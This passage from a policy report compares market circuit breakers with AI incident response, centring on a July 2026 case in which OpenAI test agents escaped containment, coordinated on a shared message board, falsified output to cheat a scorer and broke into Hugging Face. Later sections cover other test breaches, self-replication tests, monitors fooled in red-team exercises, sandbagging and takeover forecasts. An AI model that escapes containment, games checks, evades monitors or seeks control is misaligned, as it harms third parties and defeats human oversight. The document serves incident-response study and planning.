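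This worked well when a single share traded erratically. The first test across the whole market came on 24 August 2015, when US prices fell steeply at the open after heavy losses abroad. There were 1,278 halts that day, compared with 39 on a typical day. Of the 1,278, 1,061 were in exchange-traded products, mostly funds that trade like shares and whose price should follow the value of their holdings.

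When trading halted in some of the shares these funds held, traders could no longer tell what the funds were worth. Many market makers, the firms that offer to buy and sell throughout the day, cut back their offers. Some of their automated systems probably misclassified the extreme prices as faulty data and shut down. With fewer buyers and sellers, prices swung further and set off more halts. Trading stopped at least five times in 79 securities.

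More than 60% of the halts occurred because a price was rising, so they slowed the recovery. This was largely because the price band was wider at the start of the day. At 9:40 a share could fall by 10% before trading halted, but after 9:45 it could rise by only 5% before the next halt.

Wilson and colleagues found that many of the early halts seemed to be false alarms caused by bad reference prices in shares that had barely traded, and estimated that a better starting price could prevent 80% to 90% of such false alarms. Outdated prices also kept a different stop from operating, one that should have paused the entire US stock market after a 7% fall in the S&P 500. According to an SEC research note reproduced in Hedge Fund Alpha's *Equity Market Volatility*, many New York shares opened late that morning, and until they did, the official index used their closing prices from the previous Friday.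 It therefore showed a fall of at most 5.2%, while the largest fund tracking the same index had fallen by 7.8%.

The market-wide stop may still have done harm. Market makers told Wilson and colleagues that they had bought less partly because they feared a stop would leave them holding shares they couldn't sell. But Wilson and colleagues think the single-share halts probably calmed prices to some degree. They consider the New York exchange's late openings a secondary factor at most, though the exchange had a stake in how people explained that morning because critics could also blame those openings.

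### China's four-day experiment

China introduced a simpler market-wide stop on 1 January 2016. A 5% move in the CSI 300, an index of large Chinese companies, paused trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% move ended trading for the day. The index triggered both stops on 4 January, the first trading day. In a statement the next morning, the regulator defended the rule as a "cooling-off period" that protected small investors from hasty decisions (*证监会发声明回应大股东减持、熔断机制*, Science and Technology Daily, 2016).

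On 7 January the market opened at 9:30 and reached the 5% limit at 9:42. It reopened at 9:57, and the 7% limit ended trading at 9:58, according to the Hong Kong exchange's *Notification on Circuit Breaker Announcement* (2016). That evening the authorities suspended the rule. Caixin's *New Stock Market 'Circuit Breakers' Last Just Four Days* (2016) called it the shortest-lived trading rule in the history of the country's markets.

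Even this automatic stop took time to work. The reporter Tang Weijie (唐, 2016) explains that trading continued until 9:43:02 before the first halt and 9:59:09 before the second, because computers needed time to calculate the index and suspend trading. By the time the first halt took effect, the index was down 5.38%.

In a statement summarised by Kankanews (2016), the regulator blamed what economists call the magnet effect. An investor who expects trading to stop when the index has fallen 7% sells at 6%, while she still can. Others do the same, and their selling pushes the index to the limit sooner. China's design made this worse because the market reopened after the first pause only two percentage points from a stop that would last the rest of the day, which gave investors a strong reason to sell quickly. Analysts quoted in Reuters' *China Suspends Market Circuit Breaker After Stock Rout*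 (2016) considered the two limits too low and too close together.

It is less clear how much of the fall the rule caused. The regulator maintained that the rule was not the main reason, and investors had other worries that week, including weak economic data and the approaching end of a ban on share sales by large shareholders. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) supports the general mechanism. In its mathematical model of a market, prices become much more volatile as they near the limit, which makes a halt more likely, and its analysis of market data is consistent with this. Economists who have studied trading in China on those days disagree about whether the effect occurred.

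The magnet effect also depends partly on how the circuit breaker is designed. *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers*, another theoretical paper, finds that the effect is weaker if the stop depends on how volatile prices are instead of on a fixed price level.

### What carries over to AI

The lesson from Knight applies most directly to AI. A company that runs AI agents could likewise notice that something is going badly wrong before anyone knows why, and its engineers could make it worse by experimenting on the live system. With a rule for when to disconnect, they could shut the system down before diagnosing the problem. This would move part of the recognition step in the time budget to after the shutdown.

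The rule would be the company's, however, and the argument from speed is about governments. Knight's own technicians were best placed to use those 45 minutes, because an official would have had to hear about the problem and then telephone them. For incidents this short, a government can do more by requiring companies to have stop procedures than by preparing to give the order itself.

A larger difference is that these programs, like WannaCry, did not adapt to the response. Knight's router kept repeating its error, and the E-mini program reacted to trading volume but not to anyone's attempt to calm the market. Slammer sent the same packet every time, so one simple filter could block it. A capable AI agent might find a way round the filter, or learn where an automatic stop was set and keep its activity just below that level. China's investors are the closest parallel in this record, because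 they knew the trigger and changed their behaviour to get ahead of it. The stop misfired within days, even though they weren't trying to defeat it.

Exchanges also have a single operator that can stop everything, which governments facing a loss of control might lack. All E-mini trading passed through one exchange's computers, so one pause was enough. An AI agent that runs only on its developer's servers would be in a similar position. An agent with copies on many companies' machines would be more like Procter & Gamble's shares in 2010, which kept falling elsewhere after the New York Stock Exchange had slowed trading in them. The SEC solved that problem by binding every US exchange to the same rule, but no regulator has comparable authority over all the computers in the world that could run a copy.

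Automatic stops also need something to measure. Exchanges have a price for every share, updated many times a second, yet on 24 August 2015 they halted trading hundreds of times when they should not have, and may have missed one halt that was needed. Nobody has an equally clear measure of whether people are losing control of an AI system, so automatic stops on AI would have to rely on the same ambiguous signs that make people slow to recognize the problem.

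These cases show that people may have anywhere from a few minutes to an hour or two to respond when software fails, and that the useful preparation differs greatly within that range. They are weak evidence of how likely a fast AI incident is, because they became famous for their speed.

Market regulators could also improve their stops through experience. Dozens of halts on an ordinary day gave them plenty of data for adjusting the bands, and a mistaken halt usually interrupted trading for a few minutes. A stop built for AI loss of control might go years without a real trial, so its designers might not discover a badly chosen trigger until the stop was needed in an emergency.

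## How quickly the July 2026 OpenAI agent incident unfolded

The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 tried something else when a method failed, and shared what had worked with one another. This makes them much closer to the systems that the argument from speed is about than Knight's order router or the Slammer worm, which each repeated one action until people stopped them. The incident is also unusually well documented, because both companies published timelines and outside investigators read the agents' logs.

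The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of how well AI models can exploit security flaws in software. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the company ran the test in a closed environment without direct internet access. It left out some of the safeguards in its public products to measure the most the models could do. Nearly all the agents in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI had trained for persistence and did not intend to release. About 5% ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, some of which may be impossible. Agents stuck on these tasks looked for ways to cheat and inferred that Hugging Face might hold material that would help.

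The outside investigation is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, carried it out with Redwood Research, an AI safety research group. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and examined about 1,300 agent transcripts, relying heavily on AI to read them. Their agreement with OpenAI covered what the agents did between 26 June and 13 July, but not how the company responded. OpenAI is the only source for what its staff noticed and decided, and when.

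| Date (UTC) | What the agents did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Reached the internet from an environment meant to prevent it | One OpenAI team noticed at about this time |
| 27 June | Probed OpenAI's research network | Staff investigated an alert and advised that stopping the test was not required |
| 4–5 July | Overloaded a shared server until it failed | OpenAI opened a security incident and took the server offline |
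| 7–8 July | Reached the internet again | OpenAI resumed the tests |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face cut off their access |
| 16 July | | Hugging Face disclosed the break-in without knowing whose agents were responsible |
| 19 July | Took control of part of OpenAI's research infrastructure | OpenAI received an alert and began stopping the test |
| 20–21 July | | OpenAI connected its agents to the break-in, told Hugging Face and made the connection public |
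| 23–29 July | | OpenAI shut down the family of research models in stages |

### Six weeks of warning signs

Agents first reached the open internet on 26 May, during training and well before the test that led to the break-in at Hugging Face. At about the same time, more than six weeks before the break-in, one of OpenAI's internal teams saw an agent doing this. The team also saw an agent using a shared server as a message board, where agents that should have been isolated left notes for one another.

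On 27 June a security monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run and found the message board and the use of the shared server to reach other parts of the network. The on-call staff then advised that the run didn't need to be stopped. OpenAI hasn't published the staff's reasons. They may have seen the behaviour as ordinary, since agents often cheat in training and tests, usually by finding answers on public websites or in old versions of the code.

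The agents' traffic then brought down the shared server late on 4 July. This time OpenAI acted quickly. It opened a security incident at 19:50 on 5 July and had a rebuilt server running by 01:16 the next morning, less than five and a half hours later. The rebuild wiped the message board, and engineers blocked the route agents had used to gain administrator rights on the server.

The leaders handling the incident did not know about the message board or understand why it mattered that the agents were communicating. They repaired the server and resumed the tests on 7 July. By 00:06 on 8 July, less than two days after the rebuild, agents were on the internet again. Gruetzemacher advises removing the cause before relaxing containment. Here the cause was the agents' behaviour, but the repair had dealt only with the server. OpenAI accepts in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026)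 that some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response".

### The break-in

The main message board of the July incident began late on 8 July, when an agent that had concluded its task was impossible asked for ideas. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted on it. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, notes that the agents found a universal cheat for the test within four hours.

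Getting into Hugging Face took longer. The agents had been on the internet for three days before they got any internal data out of the company. Some spent 10 July asking the owners of private datasets for access, and several of these agents never got a reply.

The intrusion sped up on Saturday 11 July, when the first internal data left Hugging Face at 04:38 and an agent ran its first command on one of the company's production servers at 16:07. OpenAI says it took under 13 hours to get from that first machine to administrator access across several clusters, or groups of linked servers. It may have taken less than seven, since noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), which summarises Hugging Face's own timeline, reports that the agents had this access by 22:43.

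Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 actions that the agents took between 9 and 13 July, according to its timeline, quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026). The agents took 1,135 of these on 10 July and 7,677 on 11 July, the busiest day, when they averaged one action every 11 seconds. A person could almost have read along at that rate, but could not have kept it up for a whole weekend. The real rate was higher because the count includes only the actions Hugging Face could recover.

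Much of the speed came from the number of agents involved. Once one agent had a method that worked, others could use it within hours. The share of active agents taking part in the attack rose from about 20% to more than 90%, and about 700 took part in total. They divided the work among themselves and pursued several routes at once.

The agents also delayed one another. One asked the rest to wait while it prepared its next step. Another noted that its instructions didn't cover Hugging Face and paused until a third posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. A few refused to take part. The incident unfolded unevenly, with weeks of scattered activity, three days of searching, and then less than a day in which the agents' access grew enormously.

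The attack began to fade before anyone is known to have acted against it. At around 01:30 on 12 July, a large fraction of the agents stopped at once, including all 11 that METR identified as the most important coordinators. METR doesn't know why, but thinks some outside process probably ended their runs. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on Monday 13 July, and the last recorded action came at 14:14. The length of the intrusion is therefore a poor guide to how long a similar one would last, because its most active agents stopped early, apparently by accident.

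### Detection at Hugging Face

The fast part of the incident took place at Hugging Face, where 57 and a half hours passed between the first loss of data and the last recorded action. The company hasn't said exactly when it detected the agents, so this period can't be divided precisely into time before and after detection.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that AI-assisted monitoring found the intrusion by connecting signals from different security tools. According to noze, several of those tools had produced signals during the attack, but nobody connected or prioritized them properly at the time. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes "any day of the week", which suggests that the weekend had slowed its response.

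Hugging Face then had to work out what the agents had done. It first sent the logs to commercial AI models, but their safety filters blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. It then ran GLM-5.2, a model anyone can download, on its own computers and finished in hours an analysis that would usually take days. It advises other companies to choose and test such a model before an incident.

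The incident is direct evidence for the weak form of the argument from speed. Hugging Face improvised successfully, but it lost some time on a problem it could have found in a rehearsal. It hasn't published how much. The blocked requests delayed only the analysis of the damage, so it is unclear whether having a model ready would have ended the intrusion any sooner.

### Where the time went at OpenAI

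At OpenAI the four stages of a response took very different amounts of time.

| Stage | Elapsed time |
|---|---|
| Detection | About the same day for the internet access of 26 May; 11 and a half days from the renewed access of 8 July to the alert of 19 July |
| Recognition | Agents identified as the source by 27 June; 22 more days until staff treated their behaviour as a reason to stop the test |
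| Authorisation | No separate time published; on 19 July, some part of the five and a half hours between the alert and the first stops |
| Execution | By the next day for blocking new runs of the test; ten days for shutting down the last version of the model |

By 27 June, OpenAI's staff already knew that agents were responsible and which test they came from, which is more than a government could expect to know in the first hours of an incident. OpenAI took another three weeks to decide that the matter was serious enough to stop the test.

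Recognition and authorisation are hard to separate here because the advice of 27 June involved both interpreting the evidence and making a decision. OpenAI hasn't said whether the on-call staff had the authority to stop the run themselves, or whose agreement they would have needed. It has since promised clearer rules on who can stop a run, which suggests that the old rules left some doubt.

The 19 July alert arrived at 12:03, and responders began stopping the runs five and a half hours later, at 17:37. That interval was about 1% of the time since the June alert. By this measure, nearly all the delay arose because people had evidence but did not yet think it justified stopping the runs. Faster authorisation on 19 July would not have helped Hugging Face, where the intrusion had ended almost six days earlier.

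But the same five and a half hours are also the incident's best evidence for the argument from speed. While staff investigated the alert, agents read 956 stored secrets, including access keys for OpenAI's own security monitoring tool, and gained administrator access to a research cluster. At 17:34, three minutes before the first stops, an agent solved the challenge it had originally been given. An order within the first two hours to stop everything and diagnose the problem later would have come before OpenAI's timeline records agents reading those secrets. A similar order would also have helped Knight Capital.

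OpenAI's alerts of 27 June, 5 July and 19 July all came on weekends, as did most of the intrusion at Hugging Face. The last alert arrived just after 5 a.m. on a Sunday in San Francisco, where OpenAI is based. A plan that depends on senior staff being at work will be slowest at such times.

Responders acted quickly at first. In the early hours of 20 July, they disabled 311 parts of the server agents had used for messages and removed 22 administrator accounts agents had created. Shutting down the model took longer. OpenAI reported on 23 July that it had stopped all work involving the family of research models and locked away their weights. On 25 July it stopped all training and use of the model at issue and of models derived from it. On 29 July it found and shut down one more, little-used version.

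OpenAI's report mentions no harm from that last version in the meantime. Even so, a company with full access to its own computers needed ten days to find and shut down everything that belonged to one family of models. A government would know less about where to look. OpenAI did regain control, and it could tolerate the resulting research delays, so this was a loss-of-control incident rather than a full loss of control.

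### Whether a plan would have changed the outcome

A written escalation threshold would have been most useful on 27 June. If OpenAI's rules had required staff to pause any test in which an agent left its permitted network, the responders wouldn't have had to judge how serious the matter was. They would only have had to confirm that the agent had left, which they had largely done.

Pausing the internal test would also have caused little disruption, at least if done once. Such a pause delays some research, whereas cutting power to a data centre affects people who have nothing to do with the incident. A company can therefore set a much lower threshold for pausing a test than a government could for a shutdown.

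It's unclear how often such a rule would have applied, because OpenAI hasn't said how many similar alerts its staff saw that spring or how many proved harmless. If agents left their permitted network every week, a strict rule would have stopped a lot of work, and staff might have started making exceptions. The June alert was also probably less clear at the time than it looks in hindsight.

Better monitoring is another possible remedy. OpenAI already had AI models that monitored the reasoning and actions of other models, but it did not run them on these tests. It estimates that the current version of these monitors would have caught the first relevant activity and paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. On 19 July, staff made the first stops five and a half hours after the alert, so a day's warning would have been enough even at that pace.

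The estimate deserves some caution because OpenAI made it about its own product, after tuning its monitoring techniques to this kind of behaviour during a review. It also covers only the page to staff, not their response. On 27 June, staff received an alert, investigated it and let the test continue, and they could have done the same after an earlier page. OpenAI has since told responders to pause the activity behind the most severe alerts if they cannot rule out a real problem within 30 minutes.

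This incident was easier to recognize than another might be, because the agents' written reasoning described quite openly what they were doing. They did try to fool the test's automatic scoring, and METR found output that agents had deliberately falsified in about 7% of the transcripts, but all the falsification it found was small in scale and easy to spot. When agents explained why they wanted to alter the record, they always cited the scorer, never the people watching. If the agents had hidden their activity from staff, the 22 days could have been much longer. A rule based on what staff can see would help less in such a case.

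The agents' goal was also narrow. METR concluded that most of them attacked Hugging Face to learn how the test checked for cheating. OpenAI had not switched on the check they were trying to learn about, so the break-in could not have improved their scores. The only customer content they reached was five datasets that appeared to relate to such tests. Eight days passed between the first loss of data at Hugging Face and OpenAI's alert. Agents with a broader aim could have used that time to set up copies elsewhere.

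### How long the response window was

The length of the response window depends on which sign starts the clock. If it closed when internal data first left Hugging Face, OpenAI had these amounts of time:

| First sign | Time until the window closed |
|---|---:|
| Internet access seen by one team, 26 May | 45 days |
| Security alert, 27 June | about 2 weeks |
| Renewed internet access, 8 July | 3 days and 5 hours |

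Any of these windows would have been long enough for a company that needed 20 hours to improvise a response, if somebody had recognised the sign. They therefore only weakly support the premise that there is no time to work out who decides, and much more strongly support planning how to read a warning and whom to tell.

Hugging Face had less time to respond than OpenAI. It could not have seen the signs inside OpenAI, and according to noze, the agents had administrator access to several clusters only 18 hours after the first loss of data. Most of those hours fell on a Saturday. A company that had already settled who could make decisions and had staff on call might have stopped the agents in that time, but one that still had to arrange both would probably have been too late.

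Until 20 July, neither company knew that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. Hugging Face knew by 16 July that an autonomous AI system had attacked it, but not which model was involved. OpenAI knew that its agents had gone beyond their test, but not that they had attacked another company. On 17 July, OpenAI even wrote to Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the break-in had affected its data. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, highlights how the companies made the connection. OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel some access keys that it had found in its investigation, and learned that Hugging Face had already cancelled them because the attacker had used them.

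By then, a week had passed since Hugging Face cut off the agents. An agreed contact between AI companies might have shortened that delay if OpenAI had already suspected its own agents. The uncertainty could have been dangerous in a tenser situation. Schneier asks readers to imagine the same attack coming from a Chinese company's model, which he expects would have caused an international crisis. Officials would then have had to choose a response before knowing whether the attack was intentional.

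Governments were in an even worse position to respond. OpenAI's timeline doesn't mention any public authority helping to stop the agents, and Hugging Face says only that it reported the incident to law enforcement. A government that learned of the break-in from the public disclosure on 16 July would have found out three days after it ended. No matter how quickly its officials could have met and given orders, they could have helped Hugging Face only if OpenAI had told them what its staff saw in May or June.

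### Other test incidents of 2026

OpenAI's disclosure led other companies to check their own records. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs (Willison, 2026, quoting Anthropic's announcement). Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. The incidents involved six runs, or about one in every 23,500.

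IntelliNews' *Anthropic says Claude AI models breached three companies during cyber tests* dates the earliest incidents to April. Anthropic suspended its cybersecurity tests on 23 July and notified the organisations on 27 July, though it was still trying to reach one of them when it made the incidents public. At least 11 weeks passed between the first incident and its discovery, and two of the organisations had not noticed anything. In one incident, a model published harmful software that was online for only an hour, but 15 real systems downloaded it. A response would have had to work within minutes, but Anthropic found the incident only by reading old records.

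OpenAI's staff saw signs of the incident but underestimated them. Nothing in the published accounts suggests that Anthropic noticed its own incidents until it searched for them, so its case supports monitoring tests while they run.

Meta confirmed on 5 August that one of its models had hacked another company during a cybersecurity test, but gave no detection time. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) attributes both Meta's and Anthropic's incidents to configuration errors that gave the models internet access. Meta told Fortune (2026) that it was still investigating and would publish a full account later.

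The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported a separate case on 4 August. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the institute had deliberately given Claude Mythos 5 internet access for a test, and the model took a series of unauthorised actions online. Safeguards against cyberattacks were off, as they were in Anthropic's own incidents and OpenAI's.

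With so few cases, an average detection time would mean little. All the cases come from tests of hacking ability, where models have the skill and the instructions to attack something, so they don't show how often agents in ordinary use would behave this way or how fast they would move. The known detection times probably also understate the usual delay, since they leave out incidents that nobody has found yet.

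## What tests and expert judgement say about tempo

The 2026 incidents show how fast AI agents moved when something went wrong by accident. Capability tests measure speed more systematically, because the testers choose the target and time each run. But a test covers only one part of a loss of control, such as breaking into a network. Estimates of the whole event's tempo rest on expert judgement alone, and the experts have very different events in mind.

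### Timed attacks on a simulated network

The newest measurements come from Zero Energy, a simulated company network on which the UK AI Security Institute tests whether AI models can carry out a whole cyberattack without human help. The institute and the security firm SpecterOps spent five months designing, building and securing it. Unlike earlier simulations, it has no weak path planted for models to find, as the institute explains in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026).

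Two OpenAI models broke in anyway, the first time the institute tried them. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the results:

| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | All 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

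The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. For comparison, the AI Security Institute estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours for The Last Ones, an older and much weaker simulated network of about 20 machines.

In the invented example of a data-centre shutdown, a government with a plan needed 8 hours to respond and one without a plan needed 20. Suppose responders had noticed each of these attacks as it began, and the harm came only when the attack succeeded. At the models' median pace, both governments would have stopped GPT-6 Astra, but only the one with a plan would have stopped GPT-6.2 Astra. Neither would have stopped GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run. If responders had noticed GPT-6.2 Astra halfway through a median run, they would have had 7.7 hours left, and even the planned response would have come slightly too late.

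The 8 and the 20 are made up, so the match is partly luck. Still, an attack lasting between several hours and two days is now a realistic case, which is a reason to give windows of this length more weight than someone who knew nothing about tempo would.

A real attack could go more slowly. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards against cyberattacks. A setup error also gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). No security team was watching the network, and real defenders might have blocked the agent or forced it to work more carefully.

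Responders could also face many attacks at once, which would be worse than the single timed run. At the median cost, attacks on a hundred networks would total about $17,000, and with enough computing power they would take no longer than an attack on one.

Defenders can also respond after a run ends. The owner of a network can often take it back, as Hugging Face did. But an agent could do permanent damage, such as publishing private records, well before it controlled the whole network.

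The July break-in at a real company offers a rough comparison with the tests. Hundreds of agents working together went from their first server to administrator access in under 13 hours, a little faster than GPT-6.2 Astra's median. A few ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which failed every attempt at Zero Energy, but most ran on an unreleased model. A public model's failure in a test therefore doesn't show that an incident would unfold slowly, because the incident may involve many agents or an unreleased model.

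### How quickly the abilities grow

The institute also tracks a model's "time horizon", the length of task it can complete at a given level of reliability, measured by the time a human expert would need. It estimates, for example, that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time at cyber tasks that take experts 16 minutes. The measure does not show how fast the AI works, though it is easy to misread that way. A model with a 12-hour horizon can do a job that would take an expert 12 hours, but the model might finish it in one hour or in 20.

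The time horizon does show how soon a planner's assumptions go out of date. In November 2025 the AI Security Institute estimated that the horizon for cyber tasks was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, according to the institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. METR's results for software tasks imply a similar figure, 4.2 months. Two later models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, then beat the trend by so much that the institute's test could barely measure them. Only six of the test's tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time.

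If the horizon doubles every 4.7 months, it grows roughly sixfold in a year. For a government that reviewed its plan every two years, it would grow about 34-fold between reviews. The AI Security Institute warns that its curve is not a forecast, and longer horizons don't translate directly into shorter response windows. But the median time to break into Zero Energy fell by almost two-thirds between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, so a plan based on timings from last year's models probably allows too much time.

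### Making copies

An agent that has broken into a network still stops if its operator switches off every server it runs on, so it needs a copy somewhere else to survive. The institute tests the necessary skills with RepliBench, a set of tasks that covers obtaining a model's weights and computing power, starting a copy and keeping it running. One task is to buy computing power from a cloud provider, and another is to pass the identity checks that financial services require.

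In early 2023, the best model succeeded in less than 5% of attempts on the 11 tasks that the AI Security Institute has tracked. By summer 2025, two models succeeded in more than 60%. They were best at obtaining money and computing power and weaker at starting a copy of themselves and keeping it running. The institute thought at the time that models were unlikely to succeed in the real world, where they would have to complete every step in sequence without anyone noticing.

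A low chance of completing a sequence of steps is less reassuring when many agents try. An agent with a 60% chance of success at each of four steps completes all four only 13% of the time. But if 20 such agents try independently, there is a 94% chance that at least one succeeds. Real attempts wouldn't be fully independent, since the same obstacle could stop all of them, though the July agents also told one another what had worked.

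These figures are more than a year old, and models have improved a great deal since. They are also only success rates and don't include how long the agents took. Whether officials could cut an agent's power before it copied itself elsewhere depends on how long the copying takes, and an agent with a 60% success rate could take an hour or a month.

### Agents inside AI companies

In early 2026, METR examined whether the agents that AI companies use internally could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents that run autonomously without human knowledge or permission. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to unpublished information, including how they used and monitored the models. METR called the result its first Frontier Risk Report.

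According to the summary in METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small rogue deployment, but they could not have hidden a large one from an active company investigation or kept one running against a high-priority effort to shut it down.

METR reached this view partly by testing agents on six benchmarks and eight open-ended challenges, one of which was to hack METR's own infrastructure. When progress was easy to check, agents completed software projects that would take human experts days or weeks. They were much weaker at strategic judgement, stealth and anticipating an opponent. Agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish, or to appear to have finished. But METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which agents had done something egregious to gain long-term power.

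To test Anthropic's defences, a METR researcher spent weeks inside the company playing a misbehaving model, and disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort. The monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also covered the researcher's notes. The most advanced models still had to reason in written language to do hard tasks, so a company could read that reasoning as the equivalent of the notes.

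According to the findings, a company that discovered a rogue deployment in early 2026 and made stopping it a priority would have succeeded. This is reassuring only about the stages of a response after somebody has started investigating. OpenAI's staff took 22 days after the June alert to treat their agents' behaviour as a reason to stop the test, and being able to shut down a deployment does not shorten that delay.

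The AI Security Institute's accident fits the same pattern. On 28 July its security team noticed unusual data leaving its research systems, and found that agents in 10 of 122 runs of a cyber test had acted against real people and organisations. Staff contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it, according to the institute's *Incident Report*. That hour doesn't include the time the agents had already spent on what the institute calls sustained activity.

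METR did not expect its conclusion to last. It wrote that more robust rogue deployments would become substantially more plausible "in the coming months", and OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face soon afterwards.

### Two forecasts

Ajeya Cotra, one of the outside investigators who read the July agents' transcripts, calls the incident a major warning and perhaps the last clear one, speaking only for herself. In the cases known six months earlier, a single agent typically edited a test or opened a file of answers. In July, more than a thousand agents cooperated for days, and some risked failing their own task to help the others. This felt to her like more than half the distance to a full AI takeover of the kind that begins with agents gaining control of an AI company.

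In late August 2026 she thought leading agents would probably be able to establish a hidden rogue deployment within six months. It might then recruit newer and more capable models and weaken the company's monitoring from inside, while the company handed over more and more of its work. Agents like these would hide their actions better than the July agents did, and companies might play down the signs, so she isn't sure anyone will get such a clear warning again before it is too late.

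She expects the ability to grow fast, and her forecast is often taken as a case for a fast event. But the takeover itself would last at least as long as the company needs to build its next models, which means months. If she is right, governments have little time left to write a plan, but it doesn't follow that they would have only hours to carry it out.

Her forecast extrapolates from one large jump, in a test without some of the usual safeguards, by agents that were mostly trying to cheat an automatic scorer. She is guessing about whether another such jump would give agents a lasting goal of control, but her guess is informed, because few people outside OpenAI have seen as much of what the agents wrote.

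Benjamin Boudreaux and Alvin Moon, a policy researcher and a mathematician at RAND, think people could lose control without any event that anyone would notice. They start from social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups reach decisions. They added AI systems to a model of a deciding group and tracked which members, human or AI, had enough combined influence to settle a matter. RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), an interview with Boudreaux, describes three ways for people to lose their say:

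- People drop out of a decision because an AI system now makes it.
- AI systems become, in effect, members of the group that decides.
- An AI system chooses which options people see. Boudreaux considers this the most subtle of the three, because nobody misses an option that never appeared.

Each step in handing decisions to AI may be sensible and may even feel like a relief. The handover could still be permanent, because people would lose the skills to take decisions back, removing AI from so many institutions would be costly, and the AI systems would have to agree to return the power.

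A duty officer with authority to order a shutdown can do little in such a case, because no single act of delegation looks like an emergency that would prompt someone to call her. Boudreaux would instead measure trends, such as how often people override an AI recommendation, how long they have to decide, and how many kinds of decision one system handles. He and his colleagues at RAND are developing "agency audits" for this purpose. Their model explains how the erosion could happen, but only such measurements could show whether it is happening and how fast.

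Machine speed can also contribute to the slow erosion of human control. The House of Lords Library, in its briefing for the January 2026 debate, notes that people may stop overseeing AI properly because its decisions come too fast to follow. A government that automates its emergency response because incidents move quickly would itself give up some human control. That drawback may be worth accepting for an automatic stop with a narrow purpose.

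The July incident did little to settle the disagreement about tempo, because people who expect a sudden crisis and people who expect a gradual one can both cite it as evidence.

### When an agent hides

Cotra's scenario is hard to classify as fast or slow because most of it is hidden. Suppose an agent spends 60 days quietly gaining access to the systems a company would use to remove it. It then acts openly, and six hours later nobody can stop it. The event would seem slow to someone who studied all of it afterwards but fast to the official on duty that night.

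The response window in this example depends on what detectable signs the agent left during the 60 days. If monitoring could have detected an odd connection on day 10, the window was about 50 days, whether or not anyone looked. If the agent left no detectable sign, the window was six hours.

An agent that hides must keep its activity close to normal, which limits how much it can do in a day, and each day gives somebody another chance to notice it. In early 2026 METR found that agents were weak at stealth, and the July agents did little to hide from people.

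This advantage may be shrinking. According to the AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), its pre-release model tests indicate that several of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. METR's reassurance about readable reasoning may therefore already be out of date.

A model could also hide its abilities by deliberately performing badly in a test, which researchers call sandbagging. The AI Security Institute confirmed that models can sandbag when told to, and that sandbagging becomes harder to detect on complex tasks. At the time of those tests, the institute had not caught any model sandbagging in an ordinary test run. If one did, its results would make an incident look slower or less likely than it really was.

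### Seven warning signs

If the visible phase may last only hours, the most useful thing a government can do about tempo is to find earlier signs. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues borrowed a method for this from intelligence agencies, which used it in the Cold War to spot preparations for an attack, such as a build-up of military equipment. Analysts first list the behaviour to watch for (indicators) and then collect evidence that it is happening (indications). Their seven indicators for AI are these:

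| Indicator | What the AI system does | What people might see |
|---|---|---|
| Scheming | Pursues a hidden goal while seeming to obey | Gaps or inconsistencies in its written reasoning |
| Manipulation | Exploits vulnerable users or weak oversight | Attempts to talk an operator into granting access |
| Deception | Creates false beliefs in people | Different answers in tests and in real use |
| Self-preserving behaviour | Avoids shutdown, correction or replacement | A return to old behaviour after a safety update |
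| Unauthorised acquisition of resources | Obtains access or tools beyond its limits | Unexpected network connections or requests for permissions |
| Pursuit of unintended goals | Competently pursues a goal its developers did not intend | Success in training, then failure or harm in a new setting |
| Drift in behaviour | Gradually loses its safe behaviour | Changes to the model that nobody logged |

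An indicator gives people more time to respond if it leads them to treat an earlier event as a warning sign. Unexpected network connections are on the list, and OpenAI had seen agents reach the internet 45 days before the first data left Hugging Face. But OpenAI's staff underestimated that sign, and a list can help with this problem only if it also includes instructions for what to do when someone finds a match.

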